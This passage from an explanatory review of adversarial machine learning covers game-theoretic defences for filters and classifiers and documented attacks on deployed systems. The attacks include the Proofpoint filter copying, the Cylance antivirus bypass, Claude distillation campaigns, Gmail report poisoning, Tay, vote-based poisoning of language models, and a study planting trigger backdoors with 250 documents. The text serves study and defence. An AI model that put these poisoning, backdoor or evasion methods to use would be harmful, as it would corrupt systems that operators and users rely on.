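When a game has several equilibria, players can do badly by choosing strategies from different ones. In these games, some senders are honest, and their interests partly agree with those of the filter's operator. Suppose a newsletter publisher can mark its mail with tag A or tag B, and the operator must choose which one the filter accepts. It is an equilibrium for both to choose A, and another for both to choose B. If the publisher chooses A and the operator chooses B, the filter rejects the newsletter and both are worse off, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy.

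Brückner and colleagues therefore look for further conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave an earlier theorem on this question, but Kanzow found an error in the proof. The 2012 paper gives a revised theorem.

Probing also undermines the simultaneous model. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the learner can rely on a Nash strategy only if the attacker has no information about the classifier before creating the data, and a spammer who experiments with the filter has some. The Stackelberg model avoids both problems because the learner needs to consider only how the attacker would respond to each possible classifier. The choice of model mattered little in the email tests, where the best Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14.

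### What should a defender randomise over?

The benefit of mixing two detectors depends on how different they are. In the example they have opposite strengths. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The defender uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise. A targeted attacker picks one of them and builds an input that evades it. This input also evades the other classifier with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

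p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ

and an attack on the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses whichever is higher, so the defender should set p to 1/2, whatever the accuracy of the two classifiers. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

Randomising between two classifiers brings little benefit if both are accurate. Two classifiers that each misclassify 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the attacker still succeeds at least 98% of the time. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on email, randomising made reverse engineering harder, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew and the classifiers became more alike.

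An attacker with an input that evades both classifiers will succeed however the operator mixes them. In the two-detector game, adding a third attack that each detector catches 10% of the time would reduce the operator's guaranteed detection rate from 0.6 to 0.1. Such attacks may be common, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

Vorobeychik and Li reach a different conclusion for indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs instead of a carefully chosen one. If the attack works equally well against both classifiers, the defender gains nothing by randomising between them and should normally use the more accurate one. They consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, closer to a targeted one.

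A defender could also design the classifiers it randomises between, but there are far too many to compare. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible inputs and 2^(2^n) ways to label them. With five features, that is more than four billion labellings. This is one reason Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute equilibria. Dritsoula and colleagues found that, in their game, the defender can ignore nearly all of these classifiers. It needs only rules that flag an input when the attack's value to the attacker exceeds a threshold, and it should choose that threshold at random. The attacker uses the most profitable attacks and imitates the distribution of normal behaviour among them.

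Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend this result and illustrate it with credit card fraud. A fraudster who makes a transaction of A euros gains A if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. The bank chooses an amount G that it is willing to let the fraudster gain on average, and blocks the transaction with probability

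π(A) = max(0, 1 − G/A).

If G is €70, the bank never blocks a transaction below €70, blocks one of €100 with probability 0.3, and blocks one of €700 with probability 0.9. The fraudster's expected gain is €70 whether he tries €100 or €700, and no other amount gives him more. To apply the rule, the bank draws a number between 0 and 1 at random and blocks the transaction if the number is no higher than π(A).

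A lower G reduces fraud but blocks more honest customers. Roussillon and Loiseau calculated the best compromise from 284,807 real transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. If a false alarm costs the bank 0.6% of the transaction, it should block about 90% of €700 transactions. If the cost is 7.4%, it should block about 10%. These figures illustrate the formula and shouldn't guide a bank's decisions, because the calculation uses only the transaction amount and replaces the actual frauds with a simulated fraudster. The €70 limit applies to each attempt, and a blocked transaction costs this fraudster nothing, so ten attempts bring in €700 on average.

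### People who want a better result

Strategic classification applies the Stackelberg model to people who change their features to get a favourable decision but mean no harm. Hardt and colleagues set out the theory in *Strategic Classification* (2015). A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant then changes its features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. Jury wants its decisions to match the labels Contestant deserved before the change.

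Suppose a college wants to admit students whose ability corresponds to a test score of 70 or more. Coaching raises the score by one point for every $100 without making a student any more able, and each student would pay up to $500 to get in. If the college publishes a cutoff of 70, students with an ability as low as 65 can get in through coaching. It should publish a cutoff of 75 instead, because only students with an ability of 70 or more can reach that score for $500 or less.

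Every decision is now correct, but qualified students between 70 and 75 must pay for coaching they would not have needed if nobody gamed the test. The solution also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If coaching costs half the students only $50 a point, a cutoff of 75 admits students from that half with abilities as low as 65. A cutoff of 80 keeps out the unqualified students but also excludes some qualified students from the other half.

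*Strategic Classification* shows that, for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. If costs are separable, the best rule is always a threshold, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs have an odd consequence. For any two sets of features, changing at least one of them into the other must be free. A student with good grades and weak test scores could then turn into one with weak grades and good scores at no cost, or the reverse. The 2020 paper instead allows more general measures of distance.

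Vorobeychik argues that strategic classification and evasion are mathematically almost the same problem and differ mainly in the cost functions researchers choose. One real difference is that in strategic classification, changing a feature can be good. If coaching teaches students something, the correct label changes too, and the college may want to encourage it, whereas adding "meeting" to a spam sales pitch doesn't make it more useful to the recipient.

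A learner can sometimes benefit from publishing less. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives examples in which the learner does better by naming several possible rules, including the one it uses, than by revealing that rule. In one example, naming two rules gives a perfect result. This works only if people can't test the classifier, since one query on which the two rules disagree would reveal which one it uses. People may also affect one another's results. In *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024), the learner commits to a classifier, and the people it classifies then play a simultaneous game among themselves.

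### If the opponent doesn't fit the model

Game-theoretic defences usually assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants and how much the attacker loses by changing an input. Roussillon and Loiseau relax this assumption by allowing several types of attacker. The defender sets a separate limit G for each type. Each limit requires some probability of flagging a given input, and the defender uses the highest of these. It can learn suitable limits from labelled data without knowing how common each type is or what normal inputs look like, but it still needs to know the possible types and what each input is worth to each type.

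*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) goes further by assuming that the learner knows neither people's original features nor their costs. The learner publishes a rule, observes the response, and adjusts. If the college's cutoff is 70, many applicants will arrive with exactly 70. Applying a cutoff of 71 to those same scores would reject them all, even though many would have raised their scores to 71 if that had been the cutoff. The paper therefore measures Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) uses the same measure for learners that publish a new classifier before each person arrives.

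Roussillon and Loiseau also bound this regret for a defender that learns during use. If the defender learns a separate detection probability for every possible input, the bound grows with the number of possible inputs, which is about a billion for 30 yes-or-no features. If it learns only the limits G, the bound doesn't depend on that number. After each decision, the defender must find out whether the input was an attack and, if so, which type of attacker sent it. A bank may learn this from customer complaints, but a spam filter often won't get this information.

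Attackers who return can manipulate a defender that learns from their responses. An attacker who considers only the current round reveals what they want, but one who plans ahead may accept a loss now to get a weaker classifier later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies returning agents who maximise the discounted sum of their future gains. Zhang and colleagues' attacker plans its poisoning of an online learner in the same way.

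Other attackers don't optimise at all. In the two-detector game, the operator's guarantee still holds, because the mix catches either attack 60% of the time. But if 90% of attackers use attack 1 out of habit, always running detector 1 catches 84% of attacks, 24 percentage points more than the mix. That rate would fall to 30% if every attacker switched to attack 2, though they may never do so. In games that aren't zero-sum, a Nash strategy may not offer even this guarantee. Brückner and Scheffer warn that both players can do arbitrarily badly if the attacker departs from the equilibrium.

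Vorobeychik answers that a defender doesn't need a theory of the attacker's motives to train against attacks. Adversarial training works with altered inputs from any source, including a model of human attackers' behaviour learned from data. He cites earlier experiments in which such training was effective even when the attackers were not trying to maximise the classifier's errors.

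## Have these attacks worked on deployed systems?

Papernot and colleagues fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind, and Tramèr and colleagues copied models from Amazon's platform, but both teams had trained the target models themselves. The effects of attacks on somebody else's model are harder to establish, because outsiders can't see the model, its training data or the record of who queried it. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who found a weakness in a product or from companies describing attacks on their own systems.

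### Copying an email filter

The best documented case of copying a security classifier involves the email filtering company Proofpoint. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that collects the scores Proofpoint's filter gave to emails and trains a copy of the scoring model on them. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could study the copy to write emails that receive better scores.

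A sender normally finds out only whether an email arrived, if that. But Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines at the top of an email that most mail programs hide. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), if an email was addressed to someone who didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter might return it to the sender with the headers still attached. The attacker therefore had scores instead of labels, which makes copying the filter much easier.

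Proofpoint acknowledged that the flaw affected all versions of the product but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. The vast majority of customers also ran a second scoring engine, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent recipients at the filter and said they could also remove the score headers.

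The accounts differ on whether anyone got an email through. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the researchers bypassed the live system with malicious emails. The government entry mentions delivery only as the attacker's goal, and Pearce and Landers' short description of their code gives no delivery rate. The copying is well established, since Proofpoint did not dispute it, but the evasion is less certain. A better interim score could still help an attacker if later stages of the filter depend on it.

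Proofpoint argued that its second engine was safe from this kind of copying because it updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Lowd and Meek had left open whether what an attacker learned about a frequently retrained filter would still be useful the next day, and Proofpoint in effect claimed it would not. But a filter that updates in real time is an online learner, so it may be easier to steer even if it is harder to copy. Whether it is easier to steer depends on who can influence the data it learns from, which Proofpoint did not describe.

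### A universal bypass for an antivirus product

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it could make malware look harmless to Cylance's antivirus product by adding text associated with a particular game to the end of a file. The product used a neural network to classify programs. According to Skylight's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the researchers analysed the product's engine and found that the model was strongly biased in favour of that game, so the added text changed a malicious file's score enough to avoid detection.

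The added text did not change what the malware did when it ran, so the evasion cost was almost zero.

Estimates of the success rate vary. Skylight reported that the method worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance measured only 50% in its own tests. It does not explain the difference, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate.

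Cylance deployed a patch automatically on 21 July, three days after it learned of the problem. The company removed the features easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. It said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings Skylight had used, but doubted that it would stop similar attacks. The center based this doubt mainly on experience with image classifiers, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

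The vendor confirmed this bypass of its commercial classifier. But it is weaker evidence for the query-based methods of Lowd and Meek or Chen and colleagues, because Skylight's researchers reverse-engineered the product's engine instead of relying on its outputs. Companies that install a classifier on their customers' computers have to expect reverse engineering, whereas an email filter that runs on the provider's servers reveals much less.

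### Criminals who test before they attack

Researchers found both of these flaws, and neither vendor's statement mentions criminals using them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) provides evidence of what criminals do. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes underground services that test a malicious file against every antivirus program, and others that automatically disguise files and guarantee they will escape detection. Customers of these services are probing deployed classifiers and usually need only the labels.

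Some attackers do much less probing. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same kind of attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an invisible attachment with the names of reputable websites, hoping that the filter would count them in the email's favour. Barreno and colleagues' spammers used innocent words in a similar way, but in the Gmail case the recipient never saw the added text. Bursztein doesn't report how many of the Gmail spammer's emails got through.

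Bursztein recommends giving senders as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often anyone can test the system. But he says the widespread use of limits on accounts and internet addresses is a major reason why criminals now routinely trade both. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to have Blacklight compare queries across all accounts.

### Copying language models at scale

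The largest reported case of querying a commercial model to copy it involves Anthropic's Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The alleged aim was distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

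By Anthropic's account, the three companies wanted particular skills from distillation, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, they sought accuracy rather than fidelity. Distillation does not try to reproduce all of the original model's answers or recover its weights. Attacks that do recover weights have obtained only a single layer from large commercial models. TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini* lists Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's models among those affected.

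The 16 million exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be very strict to prevent them. Many of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A single request often looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

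Anthropic can count this traffic directly, but it had to infer who was responsible and what they wanted. It said it was highly confident in its attributions and cited IP addresses, payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The statement doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

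When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This timing is consistent with deliberate copying, although ordinary customers also switch to new models. Anthropic does not report how much the queries improved the competitors' models. That is the hardest part to establish, because a developer can combine the answers with data from many other sources.

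### False reports to a spam filter

The clearest evidence of attempts to steer a deployed classifier also comes from Bursztein. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's decision boundary. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the false labels. Bursztein says this is the most common kind of poisoning attack his team sees.

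He does not say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's behavior. Google could measure the large number of false reports, but their effect on the model would have depended on how much weight the training gave them. The attempts show that spammers consider poisoning worthwhile, but not how often it succeeds.

Bursztein first recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. Suppose honest users send 80,000 reports and an attacker sends 1,000 from each of 20 accounts. The attacker controls 20% of the reports. If the operator counts at most ten per account, and honest users rarely send more than that, the attacker's share falls to about 0.25%. To get back to 20%, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which is expensive but possible for someone who can buy them in bulk.

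He also recommends comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a fixed collection of attacks and normal content. These checks resemble the tests of updates discussed for online learners. Because of them, a spammer who sends a false report may not see any effect until the next version launches, and then can't tell which reports caused it.

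Attackers can also use feedback to hurt legitimate content. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. This was an attack on a ranking, and Bursztein doesn't say that it changed a trained model. He advises operators not to penalise anyone based on user feedback alone.

### Did users teach Tay?

The most famous supposed example of a corrupted online learner is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The usual explanation is that hostile users taught it to write these messages.

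Microsoft's early statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), supported this explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It admitted to a critical oversight but did not identify the vulnerability or explain how the model had changed, if it had.

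Tay's offensive posts have at least two other explanations. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", so some of its worst posts were copies of what users had just typed, which requires no learning. Smerity also found, in *TayAndYou*, that many of the clever or offensive replies that attracted attention were almost exact copies of older tweets. One apparently witty answer duplicated a reply from a month earlier, before Tay's launch. Smerity concluded that the training data already contained offensive material and that Tay may not have learned online at all.

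Some of Tay's offensive posts did not follow a request to repeat something. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay replied that it was made up. But a model trained on old tweets could have given that answer on its first day, without learning anything from trolls. Better evidence of learning would be a phrase that was absent from the original training data, that one group of users introduced, and that later appeared in unprompted replies to other people. Nobody outside Microsoft can check for this without the company's records, and Smerity's argument is partly speculation about how the system worked. Users certainly made a deployed system misbehave, but the episode is poor evidence that they poisoned an online learner.

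### Poisoning by vote

Language models could be a more promising target for such attacks, because providers periodically update them with users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with an ordinary account, who can only write requests and vote on the answers. The attacker gets the model to include a false claim in some of its answers and votes for those. If the provider trains on the votes, the model may start to repeat the claim to other users.

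The attack works best when the model gives the true and the false answer about equally often. If it never gives the false answer, the attacker has nothing to vote for, and if it always does, the votes barely change the model. Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of such interactions were enough to make a model adopt facts about an invented animal, repeat fake financial news, or write insecure code. The attack worked with two training methods and hardly changed the model's general abilities.

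Hillel and colleagues got their most striking results in a different experiment, where they inserted false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. When these made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. They wanted to find out how much this kind of training could change in the best case for the attacker.

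The experiments used models with seven billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial ones, and simulated the users' feedback. They also trained the models directly on the votes, without the limits on individual users that Bursztein recommends. A provider with a million ratings would have to accept 100,000 from the attacker to reach the same 10% share. It therefore matters a great deal whether an attacker needs a large share of the examples or just a certain number.

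### 250 documents in the training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, addresses this question for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Developers collect much of the pretraining text from the public web, where an attacker can also publish documents.

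The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then a string of random tokens. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, even though they made up a share of the training data more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

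| Parameters | Approximate training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The study measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably worse. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

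This differs from the averaging learner's case, where the attacker's influence depends on its share of the data. A likely reason is that every honest example pulls the average back, whereas ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model what to write after it. The researchers suggest another reason, that larger models learn more from each example. A false claim about a well-known subject might be harder to plant, since many honest documents would contradict it.

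The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

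This differs from steering as Zhang and colleagues define it, because the attacker writes all the documents in advance, doesn't see the model change, and can't adapt the next document to what the last one achieved. The training algorithm processes the text in small batches, but the attacker doesn't control when the poisoned documents appear. The study shows that an attacker may not need such control to plant a narrow behaviour. The researchers poisoned only models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, so the study doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial model.

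### Why there are so few confirmed cases

One reason is that the people who know about an attack often don't want to publish it. The Proofpoint and Cylance flaws became public because researchers reported them, but a criminal who discovers a similar flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Operators also have reasons to stay silent, since describing how they noticed an attack helps the next attacker, and admitting that it succeeded could drive customers away. Google disclosed the attempts to skew Gmail's filter but not their results, and Bursztein lists some of the filter's components only as "secret techniques".

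Operators may also fail to notice an attack. In the teacher-student model, an attack can move the weights a long way before accuracy changes. A spam filter that gradually gets worse could be doing so because of poisoned reports or just because of new kinds of spam. To tell the difference, an operator needs to know which training examples were false, and that may require checking user reports by hand.

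Simpler attacks also often work. Skylight's researchers needed a list of strings, Tay's users needed three words, and the Gmail spammer exploited how the program displayed attachments. An attacker with such options has little reason to estimate gradients or solve a control problem. Bursztein's examples suggest that criminals put more effort into obtaining accounts and testing variations in bulk than into finding the mathematically smallest change.

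Finally, many operators don't give attackers the kind of learner that the theory of steering assumes. A spammer who reports emails to Gmail can't see the model after each update or alter other people's reports. The spammer's reports are also combined with those of honest users, and Google tests the system before each launch. Proofpoint's real-time engine comes closer to the theory, but an outsider would still have to infer how it had changed by watching how it handled the next few emails.
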